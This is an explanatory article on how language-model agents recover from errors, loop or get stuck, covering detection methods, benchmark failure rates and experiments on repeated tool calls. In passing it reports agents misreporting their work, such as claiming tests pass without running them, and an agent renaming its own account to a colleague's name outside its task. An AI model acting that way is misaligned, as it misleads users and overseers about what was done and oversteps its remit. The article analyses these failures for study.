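# Error recovery, looping and getting stuck in language-model agents

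## What do error recovery, looping and getting stuck mean?

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. The tools may run commands on a computer, search the web or change records in a database. Some actions go wrong, for example because a website does not load, a file is missing or the model gets a name wrong. Error recovery means noticing the error, changing course and getting back to a state from which the task can succeed. An agent that fails to recover may repeat the action that did not work, build on a wrong result, wander off the task or stop too soon. An agent is stuck when it keeps acting but no longer makes progress.

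### The agent cycle

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead, which returns control to the user whether or not the work is complete. Engineers call this cycle "the agent loop", but it is the normal course of every run and is unrelated to looping as a fault. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, including all its actions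 and results.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the choice of the next action as

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

where $g$ is the task, $\tau_{\le t}$ is the record of all reasoning, actions and results up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The formula has a plain consequence for recovery. A failed action changes the agent's behaviour only through the record. As Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out, nothing else happens when a tool fails: the failure reaches the model as one more piece of text in a long history.

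A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses an action, and every model has a limit on context length. To stay within this limit, when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This is called context compression, and it can remove the evidence that an action has already failed.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe older agents that learned only this way. They did well on specific control tasks but usually could not generalise to open-ended ones. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned from large amounts of text. During this training a model encounters the results of its own mistakes, so it might get better at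 recovering from them.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out extended reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers can usually cap the length of that reasoning. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) set the cap at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) when testing how such models handle broken tools.

### One failed command

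Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a Python program pass its tests. The agent runs the tests, and Python reports that a module named `yaml` is missing. The agent then runs `pip install yaml` (pip is Python's standard installer), but the command fails with an error that no matching distribution was found. The package is called PyYAML, although programs import it as `yaml`.

If the model recovers, it takes the error message as evidence that the package name is wrong. It takes a few extra steps to look up the correct name and install PyYAML, then runs the tests again and reports to the user once they pass.

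From the same point, the agent may instead run `pip install yaml` again, get the same message and run it a third time. This is a loop, in which the agent repeats an earlier action, gets the same result and so gains no information.

The agent might instead guess another name that happens to belong to a package containing a different library, and pip then reports success. This is a silent error, which leaves a normal-looking but wrong result. The earlier failure was a reported error, which produces a message. Agents can miss both kinds. A reported error is easy to overlook if the agent runs the installation together with ten other commands and the message appears in the middle of a long output.

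Drift means that the agent keeps working but gradually moves away from the task. For example, the agent suspects that pip is out of date and upgrades it, which produces a warning about the project's list of dependencies. It then converts the list to a newer format and starts to tidy the files around it. Each step follows from the one before, but the tests still fail.

Early stopping means ending a run before the task is done, by giving up or by declaring success without adequate checks. Here the agent might give up and tell the user that the library is unavailable on this machine. It might also delete the line that loads the library, see the program start without an error, and say that the tests now pass, though it never ran them.

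These failures occur together in real runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The renaming was outside the task, the misdirected message was an error that the agent never noticed, and the agent was stuck while it waited.

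This kind of overlap is common in failed runs. Wang and colleagues had Claude, a language model, label 95 failed runs using an existing list of failure types, which includes step repetition, task derailment and premature termination. Each run received 2.9 labels on average.

### The four steps of recovery

To recover fully, an agent has to detect the error, find its cause, choose a different action and repair the damage already done. An agent can do some of these and fail at others, and a single task-completion score doesn't show which. Kraishan therefore recorded separately whether an agent treated a result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the failed one, and whether the run ended in the same state as a run without the fault. An agent that didn't detect the problem needs a different fix from one that detected it but couldn't find an action that worked.

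Detection takes time even when it works. Duan and colleagues describe a web task in which an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then types "SEA", for Seattle, there at step 4. It recognises the mistake at step 5 and gets back to the airline's site at step 8.

An agent that has detected an error may still be wrong about the cause. If it attributes pip's message to a network problem, it will keep waiting and retrying as long as it believes this. Wang and colleagues found this pattern often in their failed runs. In 29 of the 95, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 there was some response to the error, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form. Because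 the sample contains only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often recovery works in general, but it shows that detection alone is not enough.

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose an invalid recovery action. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tested language models on faults in online services built from many small programs. When a model had correctly named both the broken program and the type of fault, 59 to 75% of its chosen recovery actions were still invalid if it had only its instructions or a few worked examples. With retrieved reference material, the share was 40 to 62%. The remedy depended on details that the diagnosis did not contain, such as the conditions that must be met before an operation can run.

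Repair is the easiest step to forget, because the conversation can look fine while the computer is still in a bad state. In the example, the wrong package stays on the machine after the agent has installed the right one. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files, incorrect packages and bad database writes among the side effects of agents' tool calls, and argues that running agents safely requires rollback, the ability to return the machine to an earlier state. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) stresses that correcting the text in the agent's context does not restore the machine. *AgentTether* (2026) warns that a repair can also do harm, because a retry may fix the original error but break another requirement of the task.

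In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that filled in grids, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up values and committing them. The agents declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those 1,074, more than a third, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent had committed and the tool had confirmed as set.

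The four steps are a way of analysing recovery, and agents need not go through them visibly or in order. Duan and colleagues identified 725 errors that agents recovered from without outside help, and in 172 of them they could find no point where the agent recognised the error. In one example, an agent flips back and forth between two product pages although it already knows that one product is over budget. It eventually picks the other product, which removes the error, but nothing in the record resembles a diagnosis.

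### Temporary and deterministic errors

Whether an agent should change its action after an error depends on the type of error. A temporary error, such as one caused by an overloaded server or a dropped connection, clears by itself, sometimes within seconds, so the right response is often to make the same call again. A deterministic error comes back every time the agent makes the same call under the same conditions. For example, `pip install yaml` will keep failing as long as no package of that name exists.

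Woo and colleagues divide errors more finely, by the response they require. Besides temporary errors, they distinguish fixable errors, where the message shows what to change, from unrecoverable ones, such as a missing permission that the agent cannot obtain. Both are deterministic, but an unrecoverable error requires the agent to stop and tell the user, so giving up is sometimes the correct way to end a run and should not count as early stopping. They class a missing file as ambiguous because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem to the user.

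Error messages do not always show which kind of error has occurred. When a computer has no network connection, pip prints several warnings about failed connections, then ends with the same "no matching distribution" line that it prints when the package name is wrong. An agent that reads only the last line cannot tell which problem it has.

Agents can also fail by repeating an action too rarely. Woo and colleagues gave six small and mid-sized, freely downloadable models a temporary error, with no advice on what to do. Five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. A rule against ever repeating a failed action would make such agents worse.

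Retrying an action that changes something is risky because the first attempt may have worked. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, so an agent that repeats a payment after one may pay twice. Checking the account first is safer. Pakhomov and colleagues measured the effect of false failure reports in a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped runs just after a successful change to the data, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue with either the true confirmation or a false message that nothing had changed. The models completed 49% of tasks after the true confirmation and 38% after the false message.

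### An exact test for loops

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study of how to train agents out of repetition, define a loop precisely enough for a program to find it. A step counts as a loop if it makes the same call, with the same arguments, and gets the same result as an earlier step. In symbols, let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its result, and let $\kappa$ put calls into a standard form, so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments make no difference. Each step then has a signature

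$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

and step $t$ is a loop if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The results must match exactly, character for character, but the two steps need not be neighbours. In the example, the second `pip install yaml` is the first looping step. If a repeated call brings a new result, it is not a loop.

The test needs no knowledge of the task, which makes it cheap and objective. It also gives the wrong verdict in some ordinary situations.

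Suppose an agent has started a server and checks every ten seconds whether it is ready, getting "not ready" four times and then "ready". The test flags the second, third and fourth checks as loops, although the agent was right to wait. Each of those answers showed that the server was still not ready at a later time, but the test doesn't account for time. Makers of agent software work around this by hand. The model-access service OpenRouter lets developers exempt a status-checking tool from the count altogether (*Doom-Loop Detection*). OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has a separate detector for repeated status checks that show no change (*Tool-loop detection*). A blanket exemption, however, would also cover an agent that endlessly checks a server that crashed an hour ago.

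The test has a similar problem with retries after a timeout. It doesn't flag a second attempt that succeeds, because the result is new, but it flags one that also times out, even when the error is temporary and a third attempt would work. A higher threshold helps by allowing more retries. The *Agent Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent only after three repetitions of an action that ends in an error, or four of an action with any identical result.

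The opposite mistake is to miss a loop because the agent keeps making trivial changes to one failed idea. For example, it runs `pip install yaml`, then `pip3 install yaml`, then `python -m pip install yaml`, then adds an option that forces a fresh download. Every call is different, so the test finds no loop, yet the agent is stuck on the wrong package name throughout. Kraishan's results suggest that this matters in practice. After a fault, up to 22.2% of trials contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but exact copies of a call were rare. Irrelevant details can also hide a loop. If the agent includes the current time in each call, or the tool prints how long it ran, no two steps match. OpenClaw therefore ignores such details in command output.

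*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting a loop when a group of steps repeats the same action or intent without advancing the task. This covers all four pip commands, but a person or another language model has to judge what the intent was and whether the task advanced. A language model can get these judgments wrong.

| Source | What counts as repetition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
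| Chen and colleagues | Same call, arguments and result as any earlier step | First repeat |
| OpenHands | Same action and result; same action ending in an error; two action-result pairs in alternation; messages without progress | 4 times; 3 times; 6 cycles; 3 messages |
| OpenRouter | Same tool and inputs, whatever the result | Recommended: log at 2, block at 3, end the run at 6 |
| OpenClaw | Same tool and inputs; for a block, also the same result | Default: warn at 10, block at 20 |
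| Kraishan | Same tool, with any arguments | 3 calls in a row |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Same action or intent without progress | A judge's verdict |

Looping rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For example, an agent that uses the same tool to open three different files in a row counts as repeating itself under Kraishan's measure but not under Chen and colleagues'.

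## How often do agents loop, and has it become rarer?

Judging by small samples of failed runs, repetition was the most common cause of failure in a leading model of 2023 and a minor one in the leading models of early 2026. It is still common in smaller models, and in large ones when the task is close to the limit of what they can do. A score on a benchmark such as AgentBench (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows how many runs succeeded but not why the others failed. To find that out, someone has to read and label the failed runs, which is slow, so the samples tend to be small.

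### Repetition as a cause of failure

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published one such count in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) labelled by hand a single cause of failure for each of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. "Repeating failed actions" meant doing the same unproductive thing, such as repeatedly running a command that gives an error, without trying another approach. "Premature abandonment" meant stopping partway and submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer.

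| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition caused 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the two models' failures were equally likely to come from repetition, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 400 samples, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. For the rise in premature abandonment, the figure is about 7 in 100, so that rise is much less certain. Part of the rise also occurs because each run has only one label, so when one cause's share shrinks, the shares of the others grow. Among failures not caused by repetition, abandonment accounts for 8 of 19 for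 GPT-4 (42%) and 16 of 30 for o1 (53%).

o1's failures came from harder tasks than GPT-4's, because o1 solved more of the easy ones. METR estimates that this version of GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 9 minutes, and o1 on tasks that take about 39 minutes. If harder tasks produce more loops, o1's low count is more impressive, but the difficulty could also explain why o1 gave up so often.

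The difference in harnesses is a bigger problem for the comparison. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its harness ran each one. METR gave o1 a different harness because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to their results. In this harness, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and then scored all six twice. The harness ran the command with the best average score. Choosing among six scored commands may help a model escape a loop, so some of the improvement in the table may come from the harness.

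METR's other evidence partly avoids this problem. Contractors read every run by every model in five groups of tasks where newer models had done better. Early models typically failed to correct even trivial mistakes, and either looped or introduced new errors. From GPT-4o onwards, models got better at changing their approach. In a small Python debugging task, a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to fix the resulting error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place and made several bad edits with a text-replacement command, but then rewrote the whole file instead. Both models used the same simple harness as GPT-4, so the harness can't explain the difference between them. METR selected these examples from tasks on which newer models did better, so they show that recovery improved but not by how much.

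Even the best models in that study sometimes kept trying variations on a failed idea. In a security exercise, agents had to open a file in Python without knowing its encoding, the scheme that turns stored bytes into text. When their first guess failed, they tried other encodings one by one. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's encoding. A loop test that looks only for exact repeats would miss this behavior because each attempt used a different encoding.

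A later count covers the leading models of early 2026. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They ran each model twice on every task and had another language model, GPT-5.4, choose the failure type most responsible for each failed run. It had nine types to choose from, in three classes:

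- Execution: disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps, or not realising that it is time to stop.
- Coherence: losing earlier context, drifting off the task, or acting against one's own reasoning.
- Verification: stopping too early, checking wrongly or not at all, or checking too weakly to catch the fault.

Repeated steps were the main cause of 0 to 7% of failures in four leading models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They were the main cause of 23% of failures in a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, that Hua and colleagues had trained on 6,000 successful runs by a larger model.

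The small model also fails more often, so the difference is larger when measured over all runs. It solved 33.4% of the tasks, so repetition caused about 15% of all its runs to fail. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of one of the four leading models, solved 57.8%. At that success rate, if repetition caused 7% of a model's failures, it would make about 3% of all runs fail. This is a rough estimate, and 3% of the runs here is only about five. Size may not explain the difference, since the models' developers also trained them differently.

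In the four leading models, most failures had shifted to the end of the run. Verification was the largest class of failure in each, at 47 to 60%. The agent would make a plausible attempt and then finish without properly checking that it had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did check, but too superficially (36% of its failures), while GPT-5.3-Codex mostly skipped the check or got it wrong (47%). METR's count for o1 fits this pattern, because its abandonment category includes submitting an unchecked answer. In the small model, execution was the largest class, at 44%, and verification accounted for 27%.

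This shift doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become worse at checking their work. An agent that runs the same command until it runs out of steps never reaches the final check, so it can't fail there. As fewer runs break down in the middle, a larger share of the remaining failures will come at the end.

The figure of 0 to 7% covers only loops that were the main reason for a failure. If an agent repeats itself for twenty steps, escapes and then submits an unchecked answer, the run counts as a verification failure. Runs with several problems are probably common, as they were among the failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled. The figure also depends on GPT-5.4's judgement of what caused each failure, which can be hard to decide when several things went wrong.

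### Loops as tasks get harder

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, counted loops in all runs, successful or not, at three levels of difficulty. In their game, the agent starts on one Wikipedia page and has 30 steps to reach another by following links. At each step, the prompt lists the current page, the target, all the pages visited so far and up to 50 links, and the agent picks a link. Difficulty is set by the shortest route between the two pages, which is 3 or 4 links in the easy games, 5 or 6 in the medium ones and 7 or 8 in the hard ones. Even the easy games are harder than those people usually play. On a set of daily games from a public website, three of the strongest models won every time and human players won 98.5%.

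A game counts as containing a loop if the agent visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of those games that the agent still wins.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

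Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much difficulty matters. The model, the prompt and the rules stayed the same, but loops became more than six times as common and recovery about six times as rare. On the hard games nearly all models looped more than 80% of the time, and most almost never recovered. (Ziomek and colleagues also give a recovery rate of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard games, but this doesn't fit their other numbers. Opus avoided loops in only 8 of the 100 games, so it could have won at most 9, and it won 18.)

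Loops were strongly associated with losing. Gemini 3 Pro won all 14 of the hard games in which it never revisited a page, but only about 9 of the other 86. It lost 10 of the 200 easy games, and its loop and recovery rates imply that all 10 contained a loop. Across models, the success rate was about one percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of games with loops.

Loops did not necessarily cause all these defeats. A game ends when the agent reaches the target or after 30 steps, so every lost game runs the full 30, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's wins on the hard games took about 12 on average. Lost games therefore offer far more opportunities to revisit a page, and an agent that can't find the target for some other reason will probably revisit one eventually. The definition also counts sensible behaviour as looping, such as going back from a dead end to a well-connected page and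 choosing a different link. This brings new information, unlike repeating an action that returns the same result.

The number of visits to a single page is better evidence that agents were stuck. In the hard games, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page 7.1 times on average, and Kimi K2 6.2 times. Backtracking is a poor explanation for so many visits when there are only 30 steps. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in India. From step 8 to the end, it alternated between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two nearby places, except for a brief detour through three other pages. The prompt listed every earlier visit, so missing information did not cause the loop.

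In an easier game, Gemini 3 escaped a loop late. At step 9, it was on the Parthenon page and chose the link to Athens, expecting it to lead to the British Museum. At step 15, it was back on the Parthenon page and chose Athens again for much the same reason. When it returned to the page at step 26, it noted that it was in a loop, chose Ephesus instead and won within the few steps it had left.

Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether models loop because they know too little about how Wikipedia's pages connect. They showed each model 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether the first page linked directly to the second. Among ordinary models tuned to follow instructions, the score predicted success in the game fairly well. Most reasoning models did better than their score predicted, with win rates up to 20 percentage points higher than those of other models with similar knowledge, but GPT-5 mini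 performed like an ordinary model. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning improves planning. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two groups of models differ in more than their reasoning, and recognising a link between two given pages is not quite the same as thinking of a useful page to aim for.

They tried to train the skill directly by applying reinforcement learning to a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and rewarding it whenever it chose the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on the easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% on the medium ones, but it still won none of the hard ones. Each training example was a single choice, so in training the model never had to get out of a loop it had created.

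On the hard games, newer Gemini models clearly did better than older ones, but newer GPT and Claude models did not. Success rose from 15% for Gemini 2.5 to 23% for Gemini 3 and 29% for Gemini 3.1. It fell from 15% for GPT-5 to 10% for GPT-5.2, and from 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16% for Opus 4.6. With about 100 games per model, the five-point drop is only weak evidence of a decline, and the two-point drop is too small to count as evidence.

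### Why the rates do not line up

Ziomek and colleagues found loops in 86% of Gemini 3 Pro's hard games, while Hua and colleagues attributed at most 7% of failures to repetition in models of similar strength. These results are compatible because the 86% is the share of all hard games in which the agent returned to any page, even once and for a good reason, while the 7% is the share of failed runs in which repetition was the main cause.

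The rate of looping depends on which runs are counted, as well as on how a loop is defined. Loops can become rarer while their share of failed runs rises, if other kinds of failure decline faster. For example, suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 runs, 5 of them through loops, and its successor fails 10 of 100, 3 of them through loops. The number of runs that failed through loops fell from 5 to 3, but their share of failed runs rose from 10% to 30%.

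Longer runs also give an agent more chances to loop. If an agent had a 2% chance of repeating itself at every step, 18% of its 10-step runs and 87% of its 100-step runs would contain at least one repetition. Newer agents work on longer tasks, so the share of runs with a loop could rise even if agents became less likely to repeat themselves at each step.

Comparisons within a single study are safer because the definition and counting method stay the same. They support three conclusions: o1 failed through repetition less often than GPT-4, large models do so less often than a small one, and the same model loops more on harder tasks. METR's 39% and 6% and Hua and colleagues' 0 to 7% suggest that fatal loops became much rarer on computer tasks between late 2023 and early 2026. The two studies' categories are similar enough to make this likely, but nobody in either study ran the old and new models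 on the same tasks with the same harness.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents have since become much more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks from its staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

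Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Those tasks are far longer than the 9 and 39 minutes that METR estimated for GPT-4 and o1, but the measures differ because METR used a fixed set of tests, while OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the system. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

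*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Monitoring consists largely of repeated status checks, which an exact test for loops would often flag by mistake.

OpenAI's success rates are weak evidence of how often its agents loop. In October, 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks failed or needed human help, and loops could have caused anywhere from none to all of these cases. Successful runs may also contain loops. Agent running time is no better a guide. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per researcher per day, but this figure includes any time agents spend repeating the same command.

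Hua and colleagues and Ziomek and colleagues counted loops in models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Their finding that large models loop less on computer tasks probably still holds for these successors, since an agent that easily gets stuck would rarely finish half a day's work. The Wikipedia results give reason to expect that loops still occur, but on harder tasks.

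## Why does an agent repeat an action that did not work?

An agent may repeat a failed action because the record of the failed call is still in its context and the model copies the wording. It may also do so because the record is gone, so the model faces the same situation as before and makes the same choice. Experiments support both explanations, though most used small models. Other loops occur because the harness code calls the model repeatedly without a limit.

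### Copying the failed call

After a call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record made six small models more likely to repeat the failed call, even though it should have made them less likely to.

Gumaan's measure, corrective gain, compares the probability of the failed call before and after the failure. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the model gives to the call before the attempt, and $p_{\text{error}}$ its probability once the context contains the call and the error message. The gain is

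$$G = \ln p_{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{error}}$$

The gain is positive if the record made the call less likely and negative if it made the call more likely. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a change of one nat changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7.

The record adds both the wording of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also tested a neutral reply, which reads "Call recorded." and gives no hint of success or failure. The copying term is the effect of adding the call with the neutral reply, after which the call has the probability $p_{\text{neutral}}$. The meaning term is the further effect of replacing that reply with the error message:

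$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln p_{\text{neutral}} - \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \ln p_{\text{error}} - \ln p_{\text{neutral}}$$

The two terms add up to $-G$. If a model understood error messages and acted on them, the meaning term would be strongly negative.

The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Gumaan tested them in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Gumaan created the failed calls by changing correct calls according to a fixed rule. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, which names a tool that does not exist. Three models also took a second test, in which the failed action was a short Python program with one deliberate fault and the error message came from Python itself.

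The gain was negative in all six models. In the office it averaged −17.4 nats for a whole call, or about −1 nat per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. The per-token figure was similar for the Python programs. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and found that the failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure.

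In the office, the wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect and the error message for the rest. The error message also made repetition more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. Python's error messages did push the models away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was typically about 60 times as large.

Further tests on two of the models support this. A longer error message that named the correct argument made no measurable difference. A second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats to the effect of the first, so a loop may become harder to leave the longer it lasts. Most of the effect disappeared when the context held a different failed call instead, so a failure alone does not explain it.

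The results differ widely between models, however. Gumaan measured how often models produced the failed call word for word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The average was 19% after the failure and 0% before it. The rate after the failure was 27 to 43% in the three SmolLM2 models, 3% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. In those last two models, copying raised the probability of the failed call, but never enough for greedy decoding to produce it.

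### Four ways to record a failure

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The standard harness kept the call and the error message, and each of four alternatives changed one thing.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
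|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept the record but banned the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description named the tool and the type of error but did not quote the call. In the earlier probability tests, the description removed 76% of the effect across the six models. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well in the two models Gumaan tested it on, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's wording. In the free runs, the drop from 31% to 16% was in the expected direction but could be due to chance, since there were only 24 tasks.

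The ban stopped the model from completing any text identical to a call that had already failed. It clearly reduced repetition but solved no additional tasks. One run that shows why involved an agent that had converted 88 kilometres to miles and had to write the result to a file. Under the standard harness, its call to write the file failed, and it made the identical call four more times. Under the ban, it repeated the call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. These count as new calls in Gumaan's measure, although the agent had not changed its approach.

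Telling the model "do not repeat" did not change the probability of the failed call in the earlier tests. In the free runs, any effect on repetition was indistinguishable from chance. The agent solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, a difference Gumaan does not explain. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general, but a difference of four tasks is weak evidence for any explanation.

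Deleting the failed attempt had by far the worst result here, although it is often recommended because it removes text that the model might copy. Deletion restores the exact context in which the model chose the failing call, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same call. The 80% is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat. If the model chose its tokens with some randomness, it would sometimes make a different call.

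The file-writing task shows that copying does not fully explain the repetition, even in this very small model. When the harness replaced the failed call with a description, the agent still made the same call five times. It had no earlier copy to reproduce, so it must have worked out the call again from the task and the list of tools.

### Losing the record of a call

Chen and colleagues studied what happens when context compression removes the record. They used CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls. They counted a run as looping if their exact test found at least one loop, though the test also flags repeats of calls that worked. In one run, an agent counting groups of online servers on a grid searched three times for the next unvisited server. It got the same server each time because it had not marked that server as visited.

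The study's main model, Qwen3-8B, looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history in the context. In other runs, the harness kept the task and the six most recent messages, and had the model summarise everything in between each time the history passed a token limit. The loop rate rose to 57.3% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 64.7% with a limit of 2,048.

Compression mainly increased exact loops, which rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Near-copies, such as a call with one argument slightly changed, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. If compression had simply confused the model, both shares would probably have risen.

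Chen and colleagues tested the cause directly at 300 points in compressed runs where the model was about to act. For each point, they made two versions of the context, one with the record of the most recent call and its result and one without it, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since the two versions differed only in the record, removing it must have caused the increase.

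A missing record can't explain every loop, though. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. The first figure is close to the 29.0% loop rate in runs with the full history, which suggests that compression added loops to those the agent would have had anyway.

The effect of compression varies between models. It raised the loop rate from 33.3% to 42.9% in Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% in Qwen3-32B, but left it at 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries, on the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression. However, the harness summarised Gemini's history once it reached only 1,400 tokens. Agents in ordinary use have far more room, so their loop rates may be quite different.

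### Why a record can help and still invite copying

Both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-8B repeated themselves much more when the record of the call was deleted. The two studies seem to disagree, though, about whether the model is more likely to make the call when the record is present than it was before the first call. Gumaan found that it was more likely, while Chen and colleagues found that it was less likely.

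Chen and colleagues measured this at 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped. They rebuilt the context in several ways and counted how often the model chose the looping call:

| Context | Samples in which the model chose the call |
|---|---|
| Before the model first made the call | 73.7% |
| Same, with a note that the call had been proposed but not run | 73.9% |
| Full history, including the record of the call | 16.5% |
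| Full history, with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

The results probably differ mostly because the studies used different calls. Gumaan chose the failed calls by a fixed rule, and none was any model's first choice before the failure. Their probability was already low, so even moderate copying would raise it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had chosen itself and was likely to choose again. For these calls, the record of the call and its result gave the model evidence against another attempt.

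Gumaan's free runs fit this explanation. The failed calls in those runs were the model's own, and the agent repeated itself far less with the record (31%) than without it (80%). Corrective gain is measured on calls that the model would not have made, so it probably overstates how much harm error messages do in practice. Copying may still explain why the rate with the record was not lower than 31%.

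Another difference is that all of Gumaan's calls had failed, while many of the repeated calls in CodeGym had worked. Once a search has returned an answer, the model has no need to search again. An error message shows that one call failed but doesn't give the model one that works, and the failed call may still look like the best option.

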